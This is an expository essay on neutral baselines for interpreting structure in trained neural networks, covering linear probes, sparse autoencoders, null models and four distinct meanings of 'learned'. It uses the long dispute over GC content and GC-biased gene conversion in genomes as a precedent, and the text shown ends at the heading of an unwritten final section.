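# Neutral baselines for structure in trained neural networks, and the precedent of the dispute over GC content in genomes

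## What is being claimed when structure in a network is called learned?

A neutral baseline is the structure one would expect in a system if the function claimed for that structure had played no part in producing it. Biologists have long needed such baselines because some of the many regular patterns in living things look useful but arose for unrelated reasons. They disputed, for example, whether the DNA bases G and C are spread so unevenly along genomes because the pattern is useful. Researchers who look inside trained neural networks have a similar problem. They commonly say that a network "learned" the patterns they find in it, which can mean at least four different things.

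### Weights, activations and training

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, usually applies a simple non-linear function, and passes the new list to the next layer. The vector of numbers a layer produces for a given input is its activation. The weights are fixed after training, but the activations still change with each input.

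Most of the networks discussed here are language models, which take in text and give a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). They first replace each token with a vector, its embedding, taken from a table whose entries are also weights. Current language models are built on a design called the transformer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network internals, explains that each later layer of a transformer adds its output to a running sum that starts from the embeddings. A pattern in the embeddings can therefore still be visible many layers later, even if no layer has done anything with it.

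The weights usually start out as random numbers. Training then needs a loss L, a single number that is large when the model gives the actual next token a low probability. Gradient descent works out, for each weight w, how fast the loss would rise if w rose a little, and moves w a small step the other way:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η sets the size of the step. The procedure repeats this over batch after batch of text. People choose the architecture, the data and the loss, but nobody writes down what the activations should look like, and the update rule mentions neither grammar nor geography. Whatever order there is inside the finished network, someone has to go and find it.

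### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Suppose a researcher feeds a language model the names of a few thousand cities and records the activation h that one layer produces for each. Could one read the latitude and longitude of the city off those numbers? The usual way to find out is a linear probe, a simple linear model trained to read a property off activations or embeddings:

ŷ = Wh + b

Here ŷ is the predicted pair of coordinates, and W has one row for latitude and one for longitude. The researcher chooses W and b to make the errors small on some of the cities, then scores the probe on the others. Using separate cities matters because an activation has hundreds or thousands of entries, and a probe with that many adjustable numbers can fit a small enough set of cities perfectly even if the coordinates are invented. A common score is R², the share of the variation in the true coordinates that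 the predictions account for. It is 1 for a perfect map and 0 for a probe that puts every city at the average position. Researchers have recovered rough maps from language models this way.

Alain and Bengio named the probe in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), where they wanted a tool for studying what the intermediate layers of a network contribute. The probe is kept linear because a more powerful one could succeed too easily. A city's name determines its latitude, so any activation that differs from city to city contains the latitude, in the sense that a large enough lookup table could recover it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) separates the presence of information from its linear decodability, and a linear probe tests only for the latter. Neuroscientists call the problem "decoding from the retina", a phrase that *Probing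 artificial neural networks* (2021) explains. A strong enough decoder could identify objects from the state of the retina, but this would not show that the retina recognises objects. Restricting the probe removes part of this worry, but it does not justify the further assumption, which Belinkov records in *Probing Classifiers* (2021), that a linear probe reveals features the original model uses.

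A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no property chosen in advance. It is a small second network that rewrites activations as sums of a few directions, called latents, drawn from a large dictionary. In the standard version that Barez and colleagues describe, an encoder turns h into a much longer list of numbers z, a decoder turns z back into an approximation ĥ, and training keeps the following sum small:

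‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second penalises the summed sizes of the entries in z, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. Each entry of z corresponds to one direction in the dictionary. To interpret an entry, the researcher looks at the inputs on which it is large and tries to name what they share. For example, one entry might be large mostly on Scandinavian place names. A researcher using a probe chooses the meaning before the direction is fitted, whereas a researcher using an SAE assigns a meaning afterwards. Both methods rely on a fitting procedure that will return some answer for any set of vectors.

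### Four claims

Say the city probe does well on cities it was not fitted to. "The network has learned a map of the world" could then mean any of these:

1. The structure departs from chance.
2. Training produced it.
3. The network uses it.
4. It is there because the network uses it.

People easily mistake one of these claims for another. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on false discoveries in this field, lists this as a basic failure mode, in which someone measures one quantity and makes a claim about another. Its example is reporting the linear decodability of a concept as evidence that the network computes that concept.

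To test whether a probe's score departs from chance, one compares it with the scores the same procedure gives once the link between activations and geography is broken. One can shuffle the coordinates, so that Oslo gets Lima's and Lima gets Nairobi's, then fit and score a new probe, and repeat this many times. Barez and colleagues describe a similar test, the control task of Hewitt and Liang, in which the probe has to learn random labels; the real accuracy minus the control accuracy is the probe's "selectivity". A real score far above the shuffled ones establishes that the activations are related to where cities are, though perhaps indirectly. *Representation in large language models* (2025) cites a warning by Levinstein and Herrmann that a probe may track some other feature that happened to correlate with the intended one in the data. For example, a direction that separates Norwegian-looking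 names from Spanish-looking ones would predict latitude to some degree.

Testing whether training produced a structure requires a comparison with an untrained network. The natural choice is a randomised network, which has the same architecture but weights drawn at random, and is put through the same analysis. This network has learned nothing, but similar inputs may still produce similar representations. Many Spanish and Californian place names share the token "San", for example, so their representations may well be partly alike, and the analysis could recover a little geography from spelling alone. Only the structure that the trained network shows beyond this needs training to explain it. Training might have produced that additional structure in several ways. For example, newspapers tend to mention neighbouring cities together, so a model that has learned which words occur together could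 end up with city names arranged roughly as on a map, as a side effect.

Use is a causal matter, and no probe score settles it. Information that a probe can decode need not be information that the later layers exploit, as *Representation in large language models* points out, and Barez and colleagues mention that activations can hold leftovers from earlier processing which nothing downstream reads. The researcher has to intervene. If w is the probe's direction for latitude, one can delete the part of the activation that lies along it,

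h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

and let the model carry on from h̃. Does it now do worse at saying which of two cities lies further north? Or one can put Nairobi's component along w into the activation for Oslo and see whether the answers move south. Both tests have gaps. If nothing changes after the deletion, the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere, and if performance collapses, the deletion may have damaged something else that shared the direction.

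That leaves the claim that the map is there *because* the network uses it. Philosophers of biology have worked on this distinction for half a century, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) sets out two main positions. For Robert Cummins, a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of the whole. The heart's function is to pump because pumping helps the body deliver oxygen, regardless of how the heart came to be there. For Larry Wright, "the function of X is Z" means that X is there because it does Z, and that Z is a result of X's being there. Garson's *The Strangeness of Functions* illustrates the difference with the nose, which helps us breathe and also holds up glasses, though only the breathing explains why we have noses. If we treat training as analogous to natural selection, Cummins's sense of function matches the claim that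 the network uses the map, and Wright's matches the claim that the map is there because the network uses it.

Gradient descent changes weights only in directions that lower the loss, but a structure that appears during training need not have helped lower it. Each update changes a vast number of weights at once, along with every activation that depends on them. The loss determines the update, but many other properties of the activations change too. If the map of cities formed because nearby cities share contexts in the training text, then the updates lowered the loss by improving word prediction, and the fact that a straight line through the activations sorts cities by latitude may have contributed nothing to that improvement.

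Supporting the stronger claim requires evidence about how the structure arose. Barez and colleagues cite Naomi Saphra's argument that analyzing only the finished network risks misattributing the function or origin of what is found there. They also describe a design that could help, the forked run, which starts two continuations of training from the same saved point, changes a single factor, and compares the results. In the city case, one continuation would get ordinary text. The other would get text that mentions the same cities together just as often but leaves out every passage where location helps to predict the next word, such as those about distances, compass directions or time zones. The fork would have to come before any map had formed. If the map formed equally well in both, its usefulness for answering questions about location would not explain why it is there.

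Such an experiment would be expensive, and the purge could never be complete. One could also reply that predicting which cities appear together is itself one of the network's functions, and that the map may help with it. Even if so, this function is much more modest than the one originally claimed. A baseline is therefore neutral only with respect to a stated function. Word co-occurrence in the training text is a neutral explanation of the map if the claim was about reasoning over locations, but not if it was about predicting words.

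The four claims are not cumulative. A network could use structure that training did not produce, if later layers learned to use a regularity already present in the random starting weights. A by-product can also come into use late. Further training will then tend to preserve it, so its use explains why it persists but not how it began. Calling something a *learned function* is therefore a strong claim, because it means both that a part of the network does a job for the trained task and that training shaped the part for that job.

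### What counts as chance

In statistics, a null hypothesis is the supposition that the effect under study is absent. A null model is a recipe for generating data as they would look in that case. Gotelli, in *Research frontiers in null model analysis* (2001), defines null models in ecology as pattern-generating models that deliberately exclude a mechanism of interest. Run the recipe many times, take the same measurement each time, and the spread of values is the null distribution. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the usual way to place an observed score against it. With B runs of the null model,

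p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the observed one) / (B + 1)

so that twenty runs can bring p down to 1/21, about 0.048, and a hundred runs to about 0.0099. A small p means that the recipe rarely produces a score this high. It says nothing about recipes nobody ran.

"Better than chance" is therefore incomplete without a null model to define chance. *Null versus neutral models* (Gotelli and McGill, 2006) describes a null model as one that holds some features of the data constant and lets the rest vary at random. Most of the argument is about what to hold constant. A probe that can only identify which country each city is in will easily beat chance if the coordinates are shuffled across the whole world, but the same score will be no better than chance if they are shuffled only within countries. One can also keep the coordinates and randomise the whole network, or randomise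 only the layers above the trained embeddings to test what those layers add.

The chance level is often a zero-effect baseline, the value a measurement takes when there is nothing to find, such as an R² of zero or half the answers right on a yes-or-no question. A neutral baseline can be far higher, because it leaves out only the function in question and keeps every other process. Gotelli and McGill describe a sequence of models in evolutionary theory that shows the difference. The simplest is the Hardy–Weinberg equilibrium, in which a population is infinitely large, mating is random and the frequencies of gene variants do not change. The next model adds drift, the random change in frequencies that occurs because real populations are finite and chance affects which individuals leave offspring. Natural selection enters only after that. An observed change in frequencies therefore refutes the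 first model but is not yet evidence of selection, since drift also produces change. To test for selection, a biologist needs to estimate how much change drift would produce, and can do so from stretches of DNA where a mutation leaves the protein the same.

An R² of zero for the city map is a baseline of the Hardy–Weinberg kind, and beating it rules out very little. Harder baselines include the full effects of spelling, random layers and word co-occurrence, but no reasoning about location. Some of these baselines shuffle existing data, while others must model a process. Gotelli and Ulrich (2012) place ecology's neutral theory at the mechanistic end of their scale because it generates patterns from first principles instead of reshuffling observations.

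When a neutral model reproduces a pattern, people often conclude more than they should, according to the philosopher of science Bausman in *Modeling* (2018), who separates two uses of such models. Null modelling tests whether a process is needed to explain a type of pattern. If a model without the process suffices, this undermines the evidence for the process but does not show that the process was absent. Baseline modelling is used to estimate how much each of several processes contributed in a particular case. It has to assume from the start that all of them are at work and that the baseline describes its own share correctly. Subtracting a neutral model's score from the trained network's score and crediting the remainder to learned function is baseline modelling, so these assumptions need support.

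Researchers test structure in networks using shuffled labels, random weights, word counts and interventions on activations, and often call all of these controls. The question for each is which of the four claims it supports: that the structure differs from chance, that training produced it, that the network uses it, or that it is there because the network uses it.

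## What did the dispute over GC content in genomes show?

DNA has two strands built from four bases, A, C, G and T. A always pairs with T and G with C, so each position holds either an AT pair or a GC pair. The GC content of a stretch of DNA is the share of its positions that hold a GC pair. GC content ranges from about 30% to about 60% across 100,000-base pieces of the human genome, as Galtier notes in *Half a Century of Controversy* (2024), a review of the long argument over natural selection and chance in genome evolution. If each position were an independent draw with a 40% chance of being GC, nearly all such pieces would fall within half a percentage point of 40%.

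Nobody doubted that the pattern departs from chance, but biologists disagreed about what had produced it. For years, a prominent explanation was that GC-rich DNA is useful to warm-blooded animals.

### The neutral theory

Most biologists in the 1960s assumed that natural selection was the main force behind changes in genes, because genes shape bodies and bodies are shaped by selection. Motoo Kimura challenged this in 1968, as did Jack King and Thomas Jukes a year later in "Non-Darwinian Evolution". They proposed that most of the observed variation in molecules makes no difference to survival or reproduction, and that it spreads or disappears by drift.

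Galtier names two observations behind this neutral theory. Species contain a great deal of genetic variation, and proteins change at a roughly constant rate. A short calculation connects the second observation to neutrality. In a population of N individuals there are 2N copies of each gene, since everyone has one from each parent. If each copy mutates with probability μ per generation, 2Nμ new mutations appear every generation. A mutation without any effect on fitness has the same chance as any other copy of becoming the ancestor of all later copies, so it spreads to the whole population (reaches fixation) with probability 1/(2N). The rate of neutral change is then

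2Nμ × 1/(2N) = μ

Population size cancels out of the rate at which neutral changes accumulate, so if mutation rates are steady, these changes accumulate steadily, whereas adaptation to a changing environment would probably happen in bursts.

A mutation that raises fitness by a small fraction s is more likely to become fixed than a neutral one, but drift can outweigh a small advantage. Geneticists compare selection with drift using the scaled quantity S = 4Nₑs, where Nₑ, the effective population size, is the size of an idealised population with the same amount of drift. When S is far below 1, the mutation behaves almost as if it were neutral. Tomoko Ohta built on this point in her nearly neutral theory of 1973, which holds that even slightly harmful mutations can become fixed in small populations.

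### Warm blood and mutation bias

The biologist Giorgio Bernardi explained the uneven GC content by selection. He and his colleagues described vertebrate genomes as mosaics of isochores, which are stretches of DNA, hundreds of thousands of bases or longer, with fairly uniform GC content. In *The evolution of isochore patterns in vertebrate genomes*, Costantini, Cammarano and Bernardi sort human isochores into five families by GC level and report that fishes and amphibians have different patterns from mammals and birds. Mammals and birds are warm-blooded, and in 1986 Bernardi proposed that their GC-rich isochores were an adaptation to a constant, high body temperature. This made physical sense because a GC pair has three hydrogen bonds and an AT pair has two, which makes GC-rich DNA more stable in heat. Mammals and birds also became warm-blooded independently, so the GC-rich isochores they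 shared looked like evidence that warm blood required them.

Biologists later found that isochores are also prominent in the genomes of reptiles, which are cold-blooded. *GC content of vertebrate exome landscapes reveal areas of accelerated protein evolution* gives this as the reason biologists abandoned the idea. Galtier adds that the idea never had empirical support and was theoretically implausible. A single mutation in a stretch of 100,000 bases changes the GC content by only a thousandth of a percentage point, which seems unlikely to affect an animal's survival.

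Bernardi later answered this with his "neoselectionist" theory, which allowed that most single mutations are neutral when they arise. On this theory, mutations towards AT accumulate until a region's composition has shifted so far that the cell no longer packs the DNA properly, and selection then removes the individuals who carry that region. *The Impact of Recombination on Nucleotide Substitutions in the Human Genome* lists gene density, the size of introns (stretches within genes that do not code for protein) and the timing of DNA replication as features that correlate with isochores. These correlations make it plausible that isochores matter to the cell, but they would also arise if GC content varied for some other reason and the rest of the genome's organisation followed.

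The obvious neutral alternative was mutation bias. Mutations from GC to AT are generally more frequent than mutations from AT to GC. Let L be the ratio of the first rate to the second, and x the GC content. With no selection, the composition settles where the two flows balance:

(1 − x) × 1 = x × L, so x = 1/(1 + L)

If L varies along the genome, so does GC content. To account for the full range of GC content in the human genome, L would have to be about 2.3 in the GC-poorest regions and about 0.7 in the richest, so the usual bias would have to reverse in GC-rich DNA.

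### The polymorphism data

Data on genetic variation within species could test whether mutation bias alone explains GC content. A polymorphism is a position where members of a species carry different bases, called alleles. Geneticists can usually infer which allele is older by comparing the position with the same one in a related species. They can then sort the newer alleles into those that changed AT to GC and those that changed GC to AT, and record how common each has become. Mutation bias affects how many alleles of each kind arise. If nothing else is at work, both kinds should then drift in the same way, so the two groups would differ in number but have the same spread of frequencies.

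The first data on allele frequencies in mammals appeared around 1999 and showed that GC alleles were on average more common than AT alleles. Further work in 2002 found this especially in the GC-richest parts of the human genome. This counted against mutation bias, because some process was making GC alleles more common after they had arisen. In what Galtier calls "a confusing situation", the pattern looked just like natural selection in favour of GC, but the best-known reason for such selection had no support.

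Later evidence also went against mutation bias. *Large scale variation in the rate of germ-line de novo mutation* used three collections of mutations found in children but not in their parents. Selection has had almost no time to act on such mutations. From these, it estimated the GC content that each region of the human genome would reach under mutation alone. The estimate was about 32% nearly everywhere. The estimated standard deviation between regions was at most 2 percentage points, and all three collections were compatible with no variation at all.

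### GC-biased gene conversion

The explanation that prevailed was a bias in DNA repair. When an animal makes eggs or sperm, the chromosomes it inherited from its two parents pair up and exchange material, a process called recombination. It begins with a break through both strands of one chromosome, which the cell repairs using the partner chromosome as a template. During the repair, a strand from one parent's chromosome pairs with a strand from the other's over a short distance. Where their bases don't match, the cell replaces one of them, and it more often keeps the G or C. This process, called GC-biased gene conversion (gBGC), passes on G and C more often than A and T, whatever their effect on fitness.

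*Unusual mammalian usage of TGA stop codons* (Ho and Hurst, 2022) reports that in humans, 67.6% of these repairs favor the GC allele in recombination events that do not end in a full exchange of chromosome arms. It also cites an estimate that such events affect a given base about 5.9 times per million generations. A parent with one GC and one AT allele therefore passes on the GC allele only one or two more times per million transmissions than an even split would give. Like a very small fitness advantage, a bias this small can still matter if it lasts for many thousands of generations. The bias is also much stronger in recombination hotspots, the short stretches where most recombination takes place.

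If this process made the isochores, GC content should be high where recombination has long been frequent, and in mammals it is. Small chromosomes recombine more per base than large ones, and Ho and Hurst found that the smaller human chromosomes tend to be richer in GC. They also cite the first pseudoautosomal region, a short part of the X chromosome that still recombines with the Y, which has a GC content of 48%, against 39% for the rest of the X. Jackson, Bellott and colleagues (2021), in *GC-biased gene conversion in X-chromosome palindromes*, studied long mirror-image sequences whose two arms frequently convert each other. The arms had more GC than the DNA next to them, and where bases in the arms had been replaced over the past 7 million years, the new bases were one and a half times as GC-rich as the old ones.

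Critics objected that recombination hotspots move too fast to have a lasting effect on regions hundreds of thousands of bases long. Capra, Hubisz and colleagues (2013) partly answered this in *A Model-Based Analysis of GC-Biased Gene Conversion*. They searched the human and chimpanzee genomes for traces of gBGC and found that, although individual hotspots had appeared and disappeared since the two species separated, recombination rates averaged over millions of bases had stayed much the same. The bias can therefore keep acting on the same broad region even as the hotspots within it move.

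It is less clear how widely this explanation applies. Galtier, an early proponent of gBGC, calls it the major determinant of GC content variation in all domains of life. Ho and Hurst are more cautious, noting that biologists have observed strong gBGC in only a few groups, chiefly mammals and birds. In yeast, where the repairs can be observed directly, 50.03% of more than 100,000 mismatches were repaired to GC, which is not significantly different from half. The case is strongest for mammals and birds, the groups in which the dispute began.

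Both older explanations, mutation bias (the neutral one) and selection, were wrong. A geneticist in 1999 who considered only these two, and correctly ruled out mutation bias, would have concluded from good data that selection had produced the isochores. *Adaptation or biased gene conversion?* (2007) argued that the null hypothesis of molecular evolution had to be extended to include gBGC. Galtier counts the discovery of gBGC among the controversy's greatest successes, because it came from the failure of the existing hypotheses on both sides.

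Including gBGC in the baseline also changed the meaning of "neutral". Kimura's neutral alleles drift without direction, whereas gBGC pushes alleles one way and is neutral only in that the push is unrelated to the organism's fitness. *The randomness that shapes our DNA* reports an estimate that only about 5% of the human genome evolves neutrally in the strict sense, after excluding regions and mutations affected by gBGC or by selection on neighbouring sites.

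### How much GC content gBGC can produce

The strength of GC-biased gene conversion (gBGC) has the same form as the strength of selection. *The Effects of GC-Biased Gene Conversion on Patterns of Genetic Diversity* (Boman, Mugal and Backström, 2021) defines it as B = 4Nₑb, where Nₑ is the effective population size and b is the product of the average length of a converted stretch, the repair bias and the recombination rate. gBGC is therefore stronger in large populations and in regions that recombine often.

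Population genetics gives the chance that a new mutation becomes fixed, as a multiple of the chance for a neutral mutation:

AT to GC: B/(1 − e^(−B))
GC to AT: B/(e^B − 1)

For B = 1, these are 1.58 and 0.58, so mutations towards GC succeed about one and a half times as often as neutral ones, and mutations towards AT a little more than half as often. The first expression divided by the second is e^B for any B.

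GC content x stops changing when the two flows are equal. Positions that are now AT make up a share 1 − x of the stretch and mutate at a relative rate of 1. Positions that are now GC make up a share x and mutate at rate L. Multiplying each flow by its chance of fixation gives

(1 − x) × B/(1 − e^(−B)) = x × L × B/(e^B − 1)

and therefore x/(1 − x) = e^B/L, or

x = 1/(1 + L e^(−B))

With L = 2 and no gBGC, the equilibrium GC content is 1/3, or 33%. With B = 1 it is 1/(1 + 2 × 0.368), or 58%. Almost the entire human range lies between these two values, so it can be explained by gBGC weak enough that drift still strongly affects the fate of each allele. L = 2 is realistic for humans. *Interpreting GC content differences across populations at polymorphic sites* uses 2.15 in its simulations, for which mutation alone gives 32%, the same as the estimate from new mutations in children.

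Boman and colleagues applied the formula to wood white butterflies. In a Kazakh population of one species, GC-to-AT mutations were 4.15 times as frequent as the reverse (L = 4.15), and B was 0.79. Mutation alone would lead to a GC content of 19%, while mutation and B together lead to 35%. In a Swedish population of another species, L was 2.99 and B was 0.21, so mutation alone would lead to 25% and the two together to 29%. They inferred that the butterflies' common ancestor had a GC content of about 32%. The formula gives the equilibrium towards which a sequence is moving. Mammalian genomes are not at equilibrium, and a real genome may be far from it because recombination rates and population sizes change before the composition has caught up.

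Now suppose that GC is also useful, and that each GC allele has a scaled fitness advantage S. For weak forces the derivation is the same, with B + S in place of B:

x = 1/(1 + L e^(−(B + S)))

A region with 58% GC could have B = 1 and S = 0, B = 0 and S = 1, or any other pair that adds up to 1. It could even have B = 1.5 and S = −0.5, which would mean that G and C are slightly harmful there. These cases cannot be told apart from the region's composition, however precisely it is measured. Allele frequencies do not help much either, since gBGC and selection both make the favoured allele more common. The polymorphism data could therefore refute mutation bias but could not distinguish selection from gBGC, which nobody had yet included in the comparison.

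### Tests that separate gBGC from selection

To tell selection from gBGC, geneticists need observations that should differ between them. Suppose a gene has changed unusually fast in one species. If selection for a better protein was responsible, the fast change should stop near the edges of the coding sequence, because the DNA next to it does not affect the protein. If gBGC was responsible, the neighbouring DNA should have changed fast too, because the repair bias acts on any DNA within reach. Under gBGC, the gene should also lie where recombination is or was frequent, and the changes should run from AT to GC. Selection for a better protein should not generally produce that direction of change, because there is no general reason for the best amino acids to have codons rich in G and C.

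Each test has a weakness, but a pattern that passes all of them is much harder to explain by selection. A correlation with recombination is not decisive, because recombination also makes selection more efficient by separating a useful mutation from harmful ones nearby. Today's recombination map is also a poor guide to past recombination. Selection could in principle favour GC itself across a region, including the flanks.

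The mouse gene *Fxy* comes close to a natural experiment. *Hotspots of Biased Nucleotide Substitutions in Human Genes* (Berglund, Pollard and Webster, 2009) retells the case. In humans, rats and the short-tailed mouse, the gene lies on a part of the X chromosome that does not recombine with the Y. In the house mouse, a rearrangement moved one end of the gene into the pseudoautosomal region, where recombination is extremely frequent. Since the two mouse species separated, the short-tailed mouse has had one amino acid replacement in each part of the gene. The house mouse has had none in the part that did not move and 28 in the part that did. All 28 were changes from AT to GC. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all 28 would go this way by chance about once in 270 million tries. The burst affected only the relocated part, so explaining it by strong selection for a new function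 would require a remarkable coincidence. A biologist who knew only how fast the protein had changed would probably have inferred such selection.

Berglund and colleagues then looked for the same signature in people. They aligned 10,238 human genes with those of the chimpanzee and the macaque, divided them into 84,784 exons (the pieces of a gene that code for protein), and found 83 exons that had changed significantly faster on the human lineage. Of the changes between AT and GC, 57% were towards GC in these 83 exons and 71% in the 20 fastest, compared with 39% in the whole data set.

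The results from the flanking DNA are harder to explain by selection. Within 100 bases on either side of the 20 fastest-evolving exons, 60 changes went towards GC and 11 towards AT. The share towards GC was thus 85%, compared with 46% around exons in general, and the excess faded over a few thousand bases. The local recombination rate in males was 2.65, against an average of 0.92 for all exons. However, the female rate was ordinary, and the exons were not significantly closer to known hotspots. The bias towards GC was also stronger among changes that had become fixed than among current polymorphisms. This suggests that mutations towards GC were more likely to spread, not more likely to occur, although a mutation bias that has since stopped would produce the same pattern.

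In these 20 exons, 60% of the changes altered the protein, compared with 38% in general. Biologists often treat such an excess as a sign of adaptation. A standard measure divides the rate of protein-altering changes by the rate of silent ones, each corrected for the number of sites where such a change is possible. Most protein-altering changes damage the protein and disappear, so the ratio is normally well below 1, and a raised ratio suggests that selection favoured some of the changes. But gBGC can also raise the ratio, by fixing mildly harmful changes that selection would otherwise remove. *Detecting positive selection within genomes* (Ratnakumar, Mousset and colleagues, 2010) estimated that gBGC could account for more than 20% of the significantly raised ratios among primate genes, and in some of these genes it had pushed the ratio above 2.

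Outside the protein-coding genes, the most famous candidates for human adaptation were the human accelerated regions, short stretches of DNA that hardly changed across other mammals and then changed quickly in our lineage. The first on the list, HAR1, has 18 differences that are fixed in humans, all from AT to GC. Katzman, Kern and colleagues (2010), in *GC-Biased Evolution Near Human Accelerated Regions*, sequenced the 40,000 bases around each of the top 49 regions in 11 Yoruba people from Nigeria (22 copies of each chromosome). They tested whether gBGC is still active by asking whether new GC alleles are at higher frequencies than new AT alleles. They tested whether it acted in the past by asking whether fixed differences between humans and chimpanzees are more biased towards GC than current polymorphisms are.

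On the first test, 11 of the 49 neighbourhoods gave a significant result, all towards GC. On the second test, 11 gave a significant result, 10 of them towards GC. Only the neighbourhood of HAR1 was significant on both. Chance alone would produce two or three significant results out of 49, and none of the 13 control regions was significant on either test. But in a second comparison group of 62 ordinary genes, five were significant on the first test and nine on the second, so the difference in past bias between accelerated regions and genes is fairly modest.

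Katzman and colleagues also looked for selective sweeps, the loss of variation around an allele that selection has recently carried to fixation, and found no significant evidence of any. This is weak evidence against selection, because the changes could have happened at any time in the past 5 million years and their method probably cannot detect sweeps much older than 200,000 years. They do not deny that the regions have functions. HAR1 is part of a gene whose RNA is present in the developing cortex, and the human version of HAR2 increases gene activity in the developing wrist and thumb of embryos. *Adaptation or biased gene conversion?* argues, more pessimistically, that the accelerated regions mostly result from gBGC and might be the "Achilles' heel" of the human genome, places where the bias has fixed harmful changes. For most of the 49 regions, the evidence of Katzman and colleagues is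 too weak to decide between these views.

### Conservation without selection

Rapid change and the absence of change are both common signs of selection. If a sequence stays the same across many species, biologists usually infer that mutations in it were harmful and that selection removed them. Ho and Hurst found a case in which this inference appears to fail.

Every protein-coding gene ends in one of three stop codons, TAA, TGA or TAG, which are triplets of bases that mark where the protein ends. TAA is the most reliable because cells mistakenly read past it less often than the others, including TGA, and such errors produce faulty proteins. Yet mammals use TGA most often. It ends 52.4% of human genes and is more strongly conserved than TAA. Earlier researchers had concluded that selection preserves TGA in mammals.

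TGA differs from TAA by having a G in place of an A, so gBGC would favour it. The two explanations have different implications for triplets that do not end a protein. Ho and Hurst counted the same three triplets in the untranslated sequences at both ends of human genes, where they do not act as stop codons. As the surrounding DNA became richer in GC, the share of TGA rose and the share of TAA fell, almost exactly as at real stop codons. Genes in regions with more recombination were also more likely to use TGA. In all four mammalian groups they tested, the balance of changes leaned further towards TGA in GC-rich genes than in GC-poor ones. There was no significant shift in this direction in birds, nematodes, flies or plants.

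Ho and Hurst's evidence that TGA is the worse choice comes from highly expressed genes, where reading errors do the most harm and selection should be strongest. These genes use TAA more often than other genes do. Selection therefore seems to favour TAA while gBGC favours TGA, and in most human genes gBGC has the stronger effect. The general trend towards TGA is unsurprising, since the surrounding DNA has the same bias. But anyone who relied on conservation to find useful DNA would have attributed these TGA codons to natural selection.

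### Where neutral explanations fall short

Selection may still affect GC content, despite the success of gBGC. To test this, geneticists in 2008 compared 1,000-base stretches of human DNA that had almost the same recombination rate but very different GC content. They found that new GC alleles were still more common in the GC-rich stretches. When they held GC content fixed instead, recombination also had a clear effect. They concluded that weak selection and gBGC both act on GC content, and suggested that selection might work through the way the cell packs its DNA, which is close to what Bernardi had come to think. The recombination map is a weakness, because it records exchanges between chromosomes rather than gene conversion itself and misses hotspots that have died out. The geneticists did give a reason to doubt that old hotspots explain the result. Almost every kind of change is more frequent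 where recombination is high, but this was not so in GC-rich stretches with matched recombination. Their finding allows for some effect of selection but does not measure its size.

GC content can also be useful where selection is not maintaining it. Qiu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *The GC-content at the 5′ ends of human protein-coding genes*, studied the peak of GC that most vertebrate genes have near their starting point. The peak helps the cell export the gene's RNA from the nucleus and translate it into protein, but in humans mutation is wearing the peaks down. A GC peak has a function in the sense used by the philosopher Cummins, because it contributes to something the cell does. It is doubtful that it has a function in the sense used by the philosopher Wright, which requires that the peak be there because it helps.

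The original neutral theory overstated how much of protein evolution is neutral. The evidence comes largely from a test that John McDonald and Martin Kreitman introduced in 1991. It compares the ratio of protein-altering to silent changes among polymorphisms within a species with the same ratio among fixed differences between species. If all the changes were neutral, the two ratios should match. Suppose there are 20 altering polymorphisms for every 100 silent ones, but 40 altering fixed differences for every 100 silent ones. Biologists usually infer that selection drove the extra 20 to fixation.

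Estimates of this adaptive share run from nearly zero to roughly 90%, depending on the species, the genes and the statistical method. Galtier calls the range "impressively wide", and it is too wide to support a general figure. In many groups, though, changes that alter the protein are more common between species than within them, which Galtier accepts as strong evidence that a substantial fraction of protein changes were not neutral. Some of this excess may repair damage that earlier changes did to the protein, including damage from gBGC, rather than adapt the species to its environment. Berglund and colleagues also argue that gBGC alone can produce such an excess. Species with small populations fix relatively more altering changes, as expected if drift often lets mildly harmful ones through. This research therefore refuted the claim that nearly all protein changes are neutral, but confirmed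 that drift matters a great deal.

Galtier says that the question has moved from whether the neutral theory is true to how much each process contributes. He suspects that the argument lasted so long partly because researchers wanted to know different things. Some study DNA to find out how organisms adapt, so a theory of changes that don't affect fitness is of little use to them. Others want to explain the genome itself and think it is bad science to leave out neutral processes. Galtier sides with the second group, but grants that the first has used imagination and hard work to test exciting hypotheses. Whether one should presume neutrality until someone refutes it is a separate question.

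In some cases it may be a mistake to ask whether gBGC or selection was responsible. In *Interrogating the Regulatory Function of HAQERs during Human Cortical Development*, Abeykoon, Dzikowski and colleagues (2025) studied the 1,581 stretches of DNA that changed most on the human lineage, whether or not they had been conserved before. They picked 50 that were open to the cell's machinery in developing human brain tissue and silenced them in cultured cells. Silencing 26 of them made a nearby gene less active, which is causal evidence that those 26 help regulate genes.

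To find out how such stretches arose, Abeykoon and colleagues examined CpG sites, where a C is followed directly by a G. Dense clusters of these sites tend to keep DNA open, and 107 of the fast-changing stretches had gained at least 17 of them per 1,000 bases in humans. These 107 stretches include nine of the ten strongest clusters of GC-biased change in the human genome and tend to lie near the ends of chromosomes, so gBGC very probably contributed to them. But gBGC alone cannot easily explain them. A GpC site, with the two bases in the opposite order, contains just as much GC, so a bias towards G and C should create both kinds of site at about the same rate. The 107 stretches had 1.46 new CpG sites for every new GpC site, compared with 1.08 in other regions with signs of gBGC. Abeykoon and colleagues conclude that gBGC supplied many new GC pairs and that selection then favoured those that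 formed CpG sites.

The comparison is clever because its baseline includes gBGC and it measures something on which gBGC and selection should have different effects. But, as Abeykoon and colleagues acknowledge, they chose the 107 stretches for their many CpG gains, so some excess of CpG over GpC was bound to appear even without selection. They also found that CpG changes in these stretches had become fixed more often, relative to current polymorphisms, than in other regions with gBGC. This supports selection, though the choice of stretches could have affected this result too. Most of the fastest-changing DNA may also have little to do with gBGC. *Intraspecific sequence variation and complete genomes* found that only 87 of 1,596 such regions (5.5%) overlap places where gBGC is thought to have acted.

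If Abeykoon and colleagues are right, a process that operates regardless of its effect on fitness produced much of the raw material for working regulatory DNA, and selection kept some of it because it worked. The high GC content of such a stretch would then be mostly a by-product of DNA repair, but the arrangement of some of those bases into CpG sites would be there because of its function.

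## What would a neutral baseline for a neural network be?

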